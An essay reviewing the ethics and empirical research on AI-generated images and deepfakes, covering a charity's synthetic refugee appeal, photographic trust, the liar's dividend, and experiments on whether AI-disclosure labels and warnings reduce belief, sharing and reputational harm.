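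Shared defaults are also easier to fix than the habits of every photographer. AlDahoul and colleagues adjusted Stable Diffusion so that it showed men and women about equally often and gave much more balanced results by race, even for words they hadn't used in the adjustment. Commercial systems already differ greatly, so a developer whose system nearly always shows men can't claim that the technology leaves no choice. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* (2025) compares 400 pictures of American hospital executives from each of three generators. Men made up 86.5% of DALL-E's executives, 69.5% of Midjourney's and 50.3% of Imagen's.

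It is less clear which default would be right. In the last study by Sim and colleagues, 44% of participants wanted generators to match the real shares of men and women in each job, 32% wanted equal numbers, and 4% wanted pictures that reverse the stereotype. Matching reality is hard to define for aid imagery, although it sounds neutral. Many people in refugee camps are poor, but they also cook, argue, teach children and run shops. A generator that matched their incomes exactly could still show only misery.

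The last change is that there is no subject who can object to the image or correct what is said about it. In 1936 Dorothea Lange photographed Florence Owens Thompson with her children in a camp for farm workers in California, and the picture, *Migrant Mother*, became the best-known image of the Depression. Lange wrote in her notes that the family had sold the tyres from their car to buy food. In the 1970s a reporter found Thompson, who said she had never made a penny from the picture and wished Lange had never taken it. Her family said the story about the tyres was false. Thompson was also Cherokee, though generations of viewers had assumed she was white.

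Thompson's complaint came four decades late and didn't make her rich, but it corrected the record. Real subjects can embarrass the people who use their pictures, which gives photographers some reason to be careful. A generated woman has no family to deny a false caption, and there are no further facts about her, such as a trade, a sense of humour or a different ancestry, that could break the stereotype. In Blum's terms, viewers can't fail to see her as an individual, because there is no individual to see. They can only take her as an example of refugees in general, which is what the charity intended.

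A charity that generates a picture of a woman sitting in the dirt also loses an excuse that a photographer would have. The photographer can truthfully say that she was sitting there, but the charity could have shown her standing.

### The labelled appeal

The labelled version of the refugee appeal exposes no real refugee, and donors know where the picture came from. But together, the high camera angle, the destitution and the woman sitting alone with nothing to do still present refugees as helpless.

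The argument that this one appeal causes harm is weak. The appeal adds one picture to the thousands its donors have already seen, and the experiments give no reason to expect that a single glance will change how they treat anyone. But there is also little reason to expect the AI label to cancel whatever effect the picture has, since participants in the financial-manager experiment knew they were looking at AI output and their answers still shifted.

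The expressive complaint is stronger against the charity than against an anonymous poster, because donors look to the charity to tell them what refugees are like. But the same complaint applies to a similarly composed photograph of a real woman who consented, because she can't agree to appear helpless on behalf of everyone else in the camp. So the group's complaint is about equally strong either way, and generating the picture solves only the problem of what the charity would owe the woman in a photograph.

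The charity could meet most of the complaint by generating another picture, which might show a woman at eye level mending the tent or talking to a neighbour. This would cost almost nothing. If the generator keeps producing images of a helpless woman, staff can reject them, hire an illustrator or go back to photographing someone who agrees.

Charities may be reluctant to do this because they think pity brings in more money. Kate Kardol, a fundraising consultant, told the same panel that this belief is an incentive behind such images. Perhaps pity does bring in more, and the money may well do the refugees more good than the picture does them harm. But then the charity is publishing the picture to raise money, and should defend it on that ground. Wanting to spare a real woman from being photographed explains why the charity used an invented one, but not why the invented woman has to look so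 helpless.

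## How much of the wrong is deception?

Donors who see the refugee appeal without its AI notice get the same picture and the same accurate account of the camp as everyone else. Most of them will also assume that the woman outside the tent exists. Many people would say that this false assumption is the real problem with the appeal, and that the charity could fix it by adding a line to the caption. Written out, their argument covers synthetic images in general:

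1. A realistic image leads viewers to believe that a camera recorded what it shows.
2. If the image is synthetic, that belief is false.
3. The wrong in a synthetic image consists in causing this false belief.
4. An honest disclosure label prevents the false belief.
5. Therefore a labelled synthetic image is not wrong.

Hardly anyone denies that misleading people is usually wrong, but it is doubtful that deception is the only thing wrong with a harmful image. If the image is also wrong in other ways, labeling it as AI-generated removes the deception but not the other wrongs.

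The unlabelled appeal misleads donors about fewer things than it may seem to, because they are right about conditions in the camp and their money goes where they think it does. But a photograph would also have been evidence that somebody from the charity had seen the camp, and a generated picture is not. A donor who later learns that the picture is AI-generated has a reason to doubt the written account too, even though it is true.

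### Why people believe photographs

The charity can mislead donors this way only because people trust photographs more than drawings. Walton (1984), in *Transparent Pictures*, explains that trust by arguing that we literally see things through photographs, much as we see distant things through a telescope. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, illustrates the claim with Queen Victoria's Pekingese, Looty. One artist painted Looty in 1861 and another photographed her in 1865. On Walton's view, we see Looty herself in the photograph, but only the painter's version of her in the painting. A painter includes what they noticed or wanted, while a camera also records what the photographer missed, such as a stranger walking past in the background.

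Philosophers still disagree about whether looking at a photograph counts as seeing the thing photographed. In *Seeing Through Photographs*, Mizrahi (2021) defends Walton's claim that it literally does, while Cohen and Meskin, in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, try to explain why photographs are good evidence without relying on that claim. The deception argument requires only that most people take a photograph to show something that was there.

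In *Conceptual and Moral Ambiguities of Deepfakes*, Crippen describes showing people two paintings of Jesus and two film stills of actors playing him. When asked who was in the pictures, people said the paintings showed Jesus, although the two men looked different, but they mostly tried to name the actors in the stills. People seem to treat a photograph as a picture of whoever stood in front of the camera, even when that person is playing someone else. Anyone who passes off a generated picture as a photograph takes advantage of this habit. Some makers of fakes add lens flare and blur, which photographers used to regard as faults, to strengthen the impression that a camera was present.

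### What a label removes

The deception argument seems right about some images. A deepfake made at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology shows Richard Nixon on television, reading the speech his staff had prepared in case the Apollo 11 astronauts died on the Moon. Its makers present it as a deepfake to teach people about fakes. It is hard to think of anyone who has a complaint about the film when it is shown with that explanation, though someone who saw it without one might form a false belief about history.

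In UnHerd's comparison, critics attacked a documentary about the chef Anthony Bourdain that used an AI version of his voice without telling viewers, while a series that disclosed its AI version of Andy Warhol's voice was well received. But consent may also explain part of the difference, since Warhol's foundation had agreed to the AI voice and Bourdain's estranged wife denied having approved his.

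A label corrects a false belief about an image's origin, but people can lie with an image in other ways. Crippen gives two examples. During the 1991 Gulf War, American officials and commentators showed real footage of Patriot missiles taking off, followed by explosions, and wrongly said that the missiles had destroyed Iraqi Scuds. In 2003 a crowd in Baghdad pulled down a statue of Saddam Hussein, but American soldiers helped, and tight camera shots made the crowd look denser than it was. Accurately labelling the footage "recorded by a camera" would have left viewers just as misled.

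The argument fails more clearly when nobody is deceived. Members of the Reddit forum where sexual deepfakes first spread knew the videos were fake. If deception were the whole wrong, the forum would have wronged no one until somebody took a video elsewhere and passed it off as real. The actor Kristen Bell, who learned from her husband that there were sexual deepfakes of her, told Vox (*The most urgent threat of deepfakes isn't politics. It's porn*) that it was hard to think about being exploited. She could make the same complaint if every video were labeled as fake.

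A racist caricature can insult someone without deceiving viewers. Suppose somebody uses AI to exaggerate a Black politician's features in a mocking clip and labels it as AI-generated. Viewers then know that he doesn't look like that and that someone chose to make him look that way.

Crippen thinks that realism causes much of the harm in such cases, and compares two pictures to support this. In 2019 somebody secretly photographed the baseball player Alex Rodriguez on the toilet, and many commentators objected. Few had objected four years earlier, when a comedy programme faked a picture of Donald Trump in the same position. People do seem to mind the real photograph more, but it deceived nobody. It was worse because strangers had actually seen Rodriguez in private. So the authority of photographs is behind two opposite complaints. One is about deception, when people believe a false picture,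 and the other is about a true picture that nobody had a right to take.

Harris (2021), in *Video on demand*, argues that viewers may come to associate a person with what a realistic fake shows, even if they never believe it. For example, a voter who has watched an obvious fake of a politician slurring his words may think of the word "drunk" whenever the politician appears. Harris offers this as a partial answer to Öhman's puzzle, since watching a secret deepfake may change how its maker sees the woman in it more than a daydream would. The argument is plausible, but experiments have to establish whether fakes have this effect and how much a warning weakens it.

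### What fakes do to real recordings

Deception may harm people beyond those a particular fake misleads. Most of what anyone knows about public events comes from what other people say, and Rini argues that audio and video recordings help keep those people honest. Sometimes a recording exposes a lie. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's Finance Ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, who then released a recording she had made on her phone. Fukuda said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, since he heard his own voice only through his body. He soon left office. More often, Rini thinks, nobody needs to produce a recording, because people who know one might exist are more careful about what they say. She calls this function of recordings an "epistemic backstop".

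Rini fears that a few public disputes over whether a recording is real will lead people to trust any recording no more than the word of whoever supplies it. Liars would then have less fear of being exposed, even if no fake ever fooled anybody.

Rini argues that Photoshop didn't already have this effect mainly because people who doubted a photograph could still ask for a video. In 2016 a reporter accused Corey Lewandowski, then Trump's campaign manager, of grabbing her arm. The campaign replied that not one camera had captured it, but journalists found two videos from different angles. That settled the matter because nobody could have faked two matching videos so quickly, though somebody might now. Rini told Axios, "We're falling down one ledge at a time", and said she wasn't sure there was a ledge after video (*Philosophers tackle deepfakes*, 2019).

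*The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (Fallis, 2020) describes the loss more exactly, using Brian Skyrms's theory of how signals carry information. A video carries information about an event to the extent that seeing it should change how likely you think the event is. Suppose that one councillor in ten takes bribes, and that videos of councillors taking money turn up for half of the guilty and 1% of the innocent. A councillor in such a video is then guilty 85% of the time. If fakes become so common that videos turn up for 20% of the innocent, that figure falls to 22%, although the genuine videos are as accurate as ever. Skyrms measures information by taking the logarithm of how many times more likely the video makes guilt, and on that measure it falls from about 3.1 bits to 1.1.

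Those rates are invented, and the critics mostly think the real ones are less alarming. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, accept that deepfakes may produce more false alarms but think the threat could still be negligible. They compare images with animal signals, which are often deceptive too. Harmless hoverflies have a wasp's stripes, for example, but birds still do well to avoid stripes. In the councillor example, if two in every hundred innocent councillors appeared in fakes instead of one, a councillor in a video would still be guilty 74% of the time. Nobody has measured the true rates, and they surely vary by subject. A sexual video of a famous actress is probably fake, while a video of a flooded street probably isn't.

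Harris thinks calculations about videos in general miss how people use them. In *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, his essay for general readers, he points out that a video's strength as evidence depends on who supplies it. The same clip is strong evidence from a reputable news organisation but weak evidence from an anonymous account. This was true before AI, because people could always use lookalikes, change a video's speed or lie about where it came from.

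Habgood-Coote (2023) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* that photographs were never trustworthy merely because a camera made them. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of supposed ghosts, a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph any longer. Two years later, Eugène Appert sold faked pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune, the city's short-lived revolutionary government. He made them by posing actors and replacing their heads with those of real people. News photographs became reliable later, when journalists began to treat faking as a disgrace. Habgood-Coote also argued that convincing deepfakes take considerable skill. That is no longer true, but the argument about professional norms doesn't depend on it.

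The critics are probably right that recordings will not become worthless. Newspapers and courts still use video six years after Rini's paper. But relying on trusted sources works best for people those sources will vouch for. Rini notes that recordings have helped people whose word others discount, as when phone videos showed American police brutality against Black people. If viewers trust a video only as much as they trust whoever posted it, those people lose much of the benefit of having a recording.

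### When viewers take a real man for a fake

In May 2025 Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old in Gaza who was raising money to feed his family, posted a photograph of himself asking for help. *The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People* (Novak, 2025) reports that the owner of a pseudonymous Bluesky account with more than 20,000 followers noticed the garbled words "pealistic" and "spfcation" on his blanket. Image generators often produced such nonsense, so the owner concluded that Ismail was a fake made to collect donations. Ismail posted more photographs and a video of the blanket, which his mother had bought in a market before the war, but many people still didn't believe him.

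Novak established that Ismail was real by checking his identity card and talking to him on a video call while Ismail walked around the room and showed the view from the window. GoFundMe, the fundraising site, also verified his campaign. Harris has this kind of trusted source in mind, but Novak's checks took time, and few people asking for money in a war have a reporter to vouch for them.

The accuser took the claim down but remained sceptical, telling Novak that people who spend their time where half the images are synthetic come to assume that half are synthetic everywhere. In Fallis's terms, they are using the wrong rate of fakes. They can also be misled by odd lettering, since real factories print nonsense too. The same person had earlier mistaken a genuine photograph of a woman in the rubble for a fake because of the lettering on her sandals.

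Legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage someone gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. The usual example is Trump's suggestion that his enemies had faked the *Access Hollywood* recording, in which he talks about groping women. A Cameroonian official likewise dismissed a video of soldiers killing civilians. Ismail's case is different because his accuser seems to have been sincere, with nothing to hide. But the readiness to doubt that liars depend on can also harm someone when nobody is lying about them. In Gabon, opponents of President Ali Bongo claimed in late 2018 that a video of him was a deepfake. It probably wasn't, and Rini notes that the claim contributed to a failed coup.

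People also use fakes to discredit real events. In early November 2026, heavy rain flooded thousands of tents in Gaza, and a pregnant woman and three children died when a sand dune collapsed onto their tent. Soon afterwards, an image spread that showed film crews surrounding children in an artificial pool, as if the media had staged the flooding. Driver reports in *AI image attempts to cast doubt on Gaza flooding hardship* that the image was AI-generated. It contained an invisible watermark from OpenAI's software, and one camera's screen showed a different scene from the one in front of it.

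The account that first posted the image, on 14 November, correctly labelled it as AI. Two days later, somebody else shared it on Facebook, claiming it was "verified as genuine and not AI". The original label did not help the people who saw the second post. Even with the label, though, the image suggested that reporters were faking children's suffering. That accusation would have been just as false in a cartoon. So a label can tell viewers that an image is AI-generated without telling them that its message is untrue.

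A disclosure label also does not help Ismail, who needs viewers to believe that his picture is real. Labels might even hurt people like him if viewers came to expect them, because unlabeled fakes would then look more genuine, and suspicious viewers would have more reason to doubt any picture.

### Should people stop minding?

If people increasingly doubt images, that doubt could perhaps protect the people shown in fakes. The proposal is that a fake hurts its target mainly because viewers think it shows something that happened. Once everybody knows that fakes are common, viewers will stop assuming this and will learn nothing about the target from a fake. Being in one should then stop mattering, and social norms should help people dismiss it.

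Crippen cautiously argues that people could learn to see photographs as newspaper readers once saw engravings, which they knew might or might not show what had happened. Crippen compares this to Kant's point that if everyone lied, nobody would believe anyone and lying would stop working. When Crippen was in middle school, classmates produced a newspaper that linked Crippen to prostitution. It hurt a little, but it did little damage because nobody believed it.

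The proposal is appealing in some ways. An employer who knows that anybody can fake a sexual video has no excuse for dismissing a teacher because of one. General doubt would even extend the liar's dividend to victims of leaks, who could say that their real intimate pictures were fake.

But the proposal overestimates how much depends on viewers believing the image is real. In January 2018 a user of the Reddit forum asked for a sexual deepfake of Ramzan Kadyrov, the ruler of Chechnya, because of reports that he had ordered the killing of gay people. The user, whom Rini quotes, wrote, "Everyone will know it's fake, but his reputation will be done". Nobody seems to have made the video, so the prediction is untested. Pupils who pass round an obvious fake of a classmate rely on the same idea, that an image can damage someone's reputation even when everyone knows it is fake. Crippen accepts that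 pictures affect people more immediately than words do, and finds it hard to imagine a future in which sexual deepfakes stop being a problem.

Rini expects people to accept or reject a disputed recording according to what they already think of the person in it. If so, a norm of general disbelief would protect people least when others already want to think badly of them. A popular politician would easily survive a fake, but an unpopular teenager's classmates might choose to believe it, or pretend to because they find it funny.

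Doubt about recordings does the most serious harm to people who need others to believe one. The reporter who recorded Fukuda had little except her word and the tape. If everyone had assumed that recordings were probably fake, Fukuda's remark about not recognising his own voice might have been enough to keep him in office. That doubt would protect a woman targeted by a forged video, but it would take away another woman's evidence of harassment. Ismail shows that it can also leave somebody without the means to eat.

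It also matters whose norms have to change. Under the proposal, the targets of fakes would have to mind less and viewers would have to believe less, but the people who make fakes would not have to change. American journalists dealt with a similar problem by changing their own norms rather than expecting readers to live with faked news. In the 1880s they used "fake" as a neutral word for adding colour to a story, but by the late 1890s they used it as an insult, and faking could ruin a colleague's reputation.

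## Do viewers discount an image once they are told it is synthetic?

Someone who knows a video is fake has no reason to treat it as evidence of what it shows. If people always reasoned this way, an honest label would end any harm that comes from believing the fake. Harris suspected that they don't, and that a realistic fake can affect how viewers see someone even if they never believe it. Psychologists can test this by showing people the same image with and without a warning and comparing what they say afterwards.

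The results depend heavily on what researchers measure, because a label may greatly reduce belief in an image but do little to change emotions, attitudes or behaviour. Someone who watches a labelled fake of a councillor taking a bribe may stop believing it happened but still feel disgusted, think the councillor unfit for office and send the clip to a friend.

### A confession that nobody made

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran the most direct test, reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. They preregistered three experiments, recording their predictions and methods before collecting the data. In the first, 175 Americans read about a fictional local official called John Carter and then watched a one-minute video, apparently filmed in secret in a bar. For 75 of them, it was a deepfake in which Carter admits taking a bribe, and a warning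 beforehand stated that the video had "been identified and flagged as a deepfake". The other 100, the control group, saw a version of the scene in which slot machine noise covers the incriminating words.

Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes). The midpoint, 0, meant "impossible to say", the sensible answer for someone with no evidence. The control group averaged −0.40 and the warned group 0.87, a difference of nearly one standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individual answers vary. The warned group also thought Carter less suitable for public office.

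Nobody in the first experiment saw the deepfake without a warning, so it couldn't show how much the warning helped. The second, with 275 Americans, had seven groups:

| What participants saw | Average guilt rating | Judged Carter guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|
| Control video, confession inaudible | −0.29 | 10.4% |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 62.5% |
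| Deepfake, specific warning about this video | 0.62 | 47.1% |
| Real footage, no warning | 2.18 | 89.7% |
| Real footage, general warning | 1.49 | 82.1% |
| Real footage, specific (and false) warning | 1.29 | 65.8% |

Without a warning, the deepfake was as convincing as the real footage and raised the average rating 2.43 points above the control group's. With the specific warning, the deepfake still raised the rating by 0.91 points, so the warning removed about three-fifths of the effect. Each group had around 40 people, so the true fraction could be quite different, but the remaining effect was statistically significant in both experiments.

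The general warning didn't make participants any more likely to think that this particular video was a deepfake, yet it lowered their guilt ratings almost as much as the specific warning did. It also lowered guilt ratings when Carter's confession was real, and the specific warning lowered them further. This is another form of the liar's dividend, since a guilty man who could get a platform to mislabel his confession as a deepfake would benefit considerably.

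The third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used a less serious offence. In a deepfake video, a fictional vegan influencer named Amelia Palmer confesses that someone saw her eating a burger. AI software generated the video after training on three minutes of footage of an actor. Of the participants who saw it without a warning, 87.5% believed because of the video that she had eaten the burger, compared with 56.0% of those who read the warning first.

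Some people in the warned groups didn't believe the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at participants who agreed that the video was a deepfake. Of these, 53.8% in the first experiment, 44.7% in the second and 50.0% in the third still relied on it to conclude that the person was guilty. (The second figure includes people who saw only the general warning.) Psychologists call it continued influence when information keeps affecting people's judgments after they have accepted that it is false.

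These three percentages are weaker evidence than the rest. The groups had only 52, 47 and 30 members, and people sorted themselves into them by accepting the warning, so the comparison is no longer randomized. Clark and Lewandowsky coded "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" as the same answer. Someone who thinks a video is maybe a deepfake also thinks it may be real, and can reasonably give the confession some weight.

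Clark and Lewandowsky's main caveat is that some participants may have answered as they would after a film, where a confession normally settles the matter. Participants were judging a fictional man in a fictional deepfake, and film audiences readily say that a character committed a murder, although they know that the actor didn't. The participants' written explanations gave no sign of this, but Clark and Lewandowsky say they can't rule it out. An experiment about a real person would avoid the problem, but it would also bring in participants' existing opinions of that person.

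### When a withdrawn accusation leaves a gap

A larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026), replaced the confession with a witness. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, including Clark and Lewandowsky, ran two experiments, each with 1,250 British participants. Everyone read about a fictional hit-and-run in which a driver seriously injured a woman and sped away. Most then watched a deepfake of a woman on a podcast who claimed to have seen the driver and named Christian Whittaker, a local politician. Half of these viewers first read a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was likely to be false. This warning goes further than an ordinary AI label, which covers only an image's origin.

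In both experiments, the warning lowered viewers' ratings of Whittaker's guilt, but the ratings stayed well above those given by people who had never seen the video. The warning accounted for roughly 13% of the variation in viewers' ratings in the first experiment and 6% in the second.

The researchers also tried to make the fake witness less credible, to see whether the warning would then work better. In the first experiment, they gave her an Indian accent in one version and a British accent in the other, expecting prejudice against foreign accents to make the Indian-accented witness less credible. Viewers instead found her more reliable. Spearing and colleagues suggest that British listeners notice flaws in a synthetic voice more easily when the accent is their own.

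In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Viewers who heard about the fraud convictions gave lower guilt ratings, but the warning made less difference to them than to viewers who heard the doctor introduction. Even on viewers who heard about the convictions and were also warned, the video had about half the effect it had with the doctor introduction and no warning.

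Spearing and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to how people make sense of events. If participants reject the accusation against Whittaker, they no longer know who drove the car in the crime, and his is the only name they have been given. People dislike such gaps and may fill them with information they know to be bad.

This explanation fits the hit-and-run better than it fits John Carter's confession, because if the confession is fake, there may never have been a bribe to explain. Something else must explain why the confession still influences viewers, and Clark and Lewandowsky suspect that people trust their eyes over the warning. In all three experiments, participants who thought the video was fake were more likely to mention flaws they had spotted in it than the warning they had just read. If Clark and Lewandowsky are right, warnings may become less effective as generators improve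 and leave fewer flaws to spot.

### Believing a post and passing it on

Most people see synthetic images in a feed, with a small label at most. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues tested such labels on 7,579 Americans in two experiments in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. One post implied that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism. Some participants saw the post alone, and others saw it labeled with a banner below the image. They rated how likely they would be to share it, did some unrelated tasks, and then rated how much they believed its claim.

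On average, labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. This is a modest effect, which would move someone from the median to about the 41st percentile. Labels also lowered the stated likelihood of sharing by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations.

The effect on belief depended on the label's wording. In the first experiment, a banner reading "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 and one reading "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. In the second, a banner that said the image was AI-generated and warned that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. The plain AI label reduced sharing by only 0.04 and 0.07 in the two experiments, differences that could easily be chance.

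People can believe a post less but share it just as readily. Wittenberg and colleagues note that belief is only one reason for sharing, along with entertainment and personal relevance. This matters for demeaning images. People who share a racist clip because they find it funny aren't relying on it being true, so an AI label gives them no reason to stop.

The experiments measured intentions to share, not actual sharing, and each participant saw a single post with few distractions. Some still said they had missed the label at first, and more would presumably miss it while scrolling through a real feed. The effects may therefore be smaller outside the laboratory.

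Labels seem to have even less effect when the content is harmless. Fu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *From AI labels to trust*, had 617 people watch an AI-generated video about the Pomodoro method, a way of dividing work into short timed sessions. Those who saw an AI label in the corner throughout thought the video less authentic, but the label had no direct effect on whether they trusted the video, thought it risky to rely on or meant to share it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that, in a representative sample of British adults, labeling a written article lowered its perceived accuracy but had little other effect.

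### Do labels make other pictures seem truer?

Labels might also lead viewers to trust unlabelled pictures, if they assume that somebody has checked everything and labelled the bad items. Researchers call this the implied truth effect, and first found it with fact-checkers' warnings on news stories.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, designed a survey that could detect whether viewers discount images labelled as AI-generated. They asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge 24 social media posts, half with true claims and half with false ones. Within each half, six posts had AI-generated pictures and six had human-made pictures. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI-generated picture, and a third group saw the same labelling system with one in three posts mislabelled.

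The two groups that saw labels did better only on false claims with AI-generated pictures, which participants correctly rejected 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. Labels also made people more likely to reject true claims with AI-generated pictures and to believe false claims with human-made pictures. Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, by 0.05 standard deviations. This suggests that labels didn't make people think harder, which should have improved their judgment of all the posts.

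The pattern suggests that participants took "AI-generated" to mean "false" and no label to mean "true". This shortcut fails when an AI-generated image illustrates a true claim, and it helps people who mislead with real photographs, such as an old picture of a riot with a new date in the caption.

Participants who saw labels were just as good at recognising true claims with human-made pictures as those who didn't. This suggests that labels don't make viewers more suspicious of genuine pictures without one, like Saeed Ismail's photograph of himself in Gaza. A false label could still hurt someone like Ismail, as the guilt ratings for Carter's real confession show.

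Other evidence on spillover is mixed. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a study of AI labels on written headlines that found none. In the hit-and-run experiments, people who had read the deepfake warning also trusted the accompanying voiceover less. Both effects might exist, since a label on one picture in a feed encourages people to compare it with the others, while a warning before a single video may simply make them wary. Nobody has tested this directly on pictures of the same kind.

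### Fear survives the label, but trust doesn't

Campaigners use images to rouse emotion, and that may not require viewers to believe the images are photographs. Bünzli and Eppler (2026), in *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action*, studied this with 2,580 Americans and AI-generated pictures of floods, wildfires and hurricanes. In their first two experiments, realistic pictures roused more fear, sadness, guilt and despair than a written appeal alone. They also made people feel pressured, and the two reactions seem to have cancelled each other out. People who saw the realistic pictures were not significantly more willing to make sacrifices, such as paying more for petrol, than people who read only the text.

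The third experiment, with 1,494 of the participants, tested the effect of the picture's origin. Some participants read only the text, some also saw a realistic picture, and some saw the picture with a label stating that AI had created it. Bünzli and Eppler then split those who saw the unlabeled picture by whether they took it for a photograph. The figures for emotion and trust are differences from the text-only group, on seven-point scales.

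| What participants saw and believed | Fear, sadness, guilt and despair | Trust in the sender | Willingness to make sacrifices (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Baseline | Baseline | 4.8 |
| Picture, taken for a photograph | +1.07 | No significant change | 4.9 |
| Picture, suspected to be AI or unsure | +1.10 | −0.62 | 4.3 |
| Picture labelled as AI-generated | +1.11 | −0.60 | 4.6 |

The emotional effect was almost identical in all three picture groups, but trust in the sender fell by about 0.6 points whenever viewers knew or suspected that AI had made the picture. The emotional response need not be a mistake, because people also cry at novels, and a picture of a flooded city can be a fair warning of what may come.

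The last column is harder to interpret. Bünzli and Eppler conclude that pictures backfire when viewers suspect AI and nobody has disclosed it. But they randomly assigned people only to the text, the picture or the labelled picture. They didn't randomly assign suspicion, and people who dislike climate campaigns might be quicker to suspect one of faking its pictures. The researchers adjusted for political orientation, which helps but can't rule out this explanation. The labelled group's lower willingness to act could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence on emotion and trust, but much weaker evidence that undisclosed AI makes people less willing to act.

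The refugee appeal has a similar structure, with a distressing picture, a request and a sender who wants the viewer's trust. If donors react the same way, they would feel about as much pity for an image labelled as AI as for an unlabelled one, but would think less of the charity. The reason given for using AI may also matter. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study by Li and Lu of AI-generated news images. Readers responded better when the publisher said it had used AI to protect somebody's privacy than when it cited cost or gave a bare disclaimer. The images still lowered trust in the organisation compared with photographs. So donors would probably accept safety as a reason for using AI more readily than a tight budget.

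Whether a label changes an emotional reaction may also depend on the emotion. Eiserbeck, Maier and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake smiles matter less*, recorded the brain activity of 30 people as they looked at photographs of smiling, neutral and angry faces. Every photograph showed a real person, but the word "REAL" or "FAKE" appeared before each one. Participants rated smiles labelled fake as slightly less positive than smiles labelled real (73.1 against 75.0 on a 101-point scale), but rated angry faces about the same either way. Some early brain responses that normally distinguish a smile from a neutral face appeared only when people thought the smile was real. Angry faces produced the usual responses with either label.

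The researchers propose that people can safely discount a friendly face that belongs to nobody, but take a risk if they ignore a possible threat. They suggest that fake negative content may keep its force even after it is exposed. This is a big conclusion to draw from 30 people and a gap of less than two points on the scale. In addition, the brain recordings showed no significant difference between "real" and "fake" smiles when the researchers compared them directly.

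*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which 30 participants saw real and AI-generated faces with a correct label of their origin, an incorrect label or none. The labels drew early attention, and incorrect ones seemed to make people reconsider the face. But a brain signal that researchers use to measure emotional engagement was the same in every condition.

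Some other results fit the idea that good impressions are easier to withdraw than bad ones. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a paper on AI art, cites evidence that people who have formed a first impression of a work rate it lower if they then learn that AI made it. Bünzli and Eppler's participants likewise withdrew their trust, a good impression, while their fear, a negative reaction, remained. But this is only a pattern across very different studies. A fair test would compare a labelled deepfake of an official taking a bribe with one of the same official returning a lost wallet.

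### Damage to a politician who never said it

A correction may change what people believe someone did more easily than it changes their opinion of that person. Michael Hameleers and three colleagues studied deepfakes of politicians in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). According to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026), the team recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands and questioned them three times over a week in 2021. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who stormed the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme speech against immigration. Other participants watched a genuine address.

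Participants found the fakes far less believable than the genuine videos, but their opinions of Pelosi and Buma fell anyway. Supporters' opinions fell most, perhaps because opponents' ratings were already too low to drop much. Reading a detailed fact-check straight after the video made participants believe it even less but did not repair the politician's reputation. General advice beforehand about spotting false news had almost no effect.

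The Pelosi video worsened American viewers' opinion of her but did not increase their support for the riot. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week in both countries. Among Americans, a second viewing made the damage worse without making the video more believable.

These results don't quite show that people who *knew* the videos were fake thought less of the politicians. The videos were rated less believable only on average, so some participants may have half-believed them and accounted for much of the drop in opinion. Clark and Lewandowsky tried to deal with this problem by looking separately at people who accepted the warning, but that analysis has the difficulties already described. The videos were also clumsy by current standards, with voice actors and visible glitches. A better fake might do more damage because more people would believe it, but that would be ordinary deception,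 not continued influence.

The findings partly support Harris's suggestion that viewers associate a person with what a fake shows, but they also suggest that the association is weak if nothing reinforces it. Viewers could weigh one strange video of Pelosi against her decades in public life. Someone whom most viewers know only from the fake lacks that protection, as does someone whose classmates bring it up every day.

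### Retouched bodies

Researchers have tested disclosure longest on fashion images. Advertisements often show thin models edited to look even thinner, and looking at such pictures tends to make women less satisfied with their own bodies. Campaigners proposed adding a notice such as "this image has been digitally altered", expecting that women who knew a picture was unreal would stop comparing themselves with it. In Australia, a voluntary code for the fashion, media and advertising industries recommends such notices.

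Disclaimers can tell people something they might have missed. *Altered Images* describes an experiment in which more than half of the participants failed to notice that someone had airbrushed a photograph, and many who did notice couldn't say what had changed. But the information doesn't seem to make viewers feel better. *A systematic review on the effects of media disclaimers* covers 15 experiments and concludes that disclaimers did not reduce body dissatisfaction or bad mood. According to York University's *Some disclaimers may even harm at-risk women*, 11 of the studies found them ineffective.

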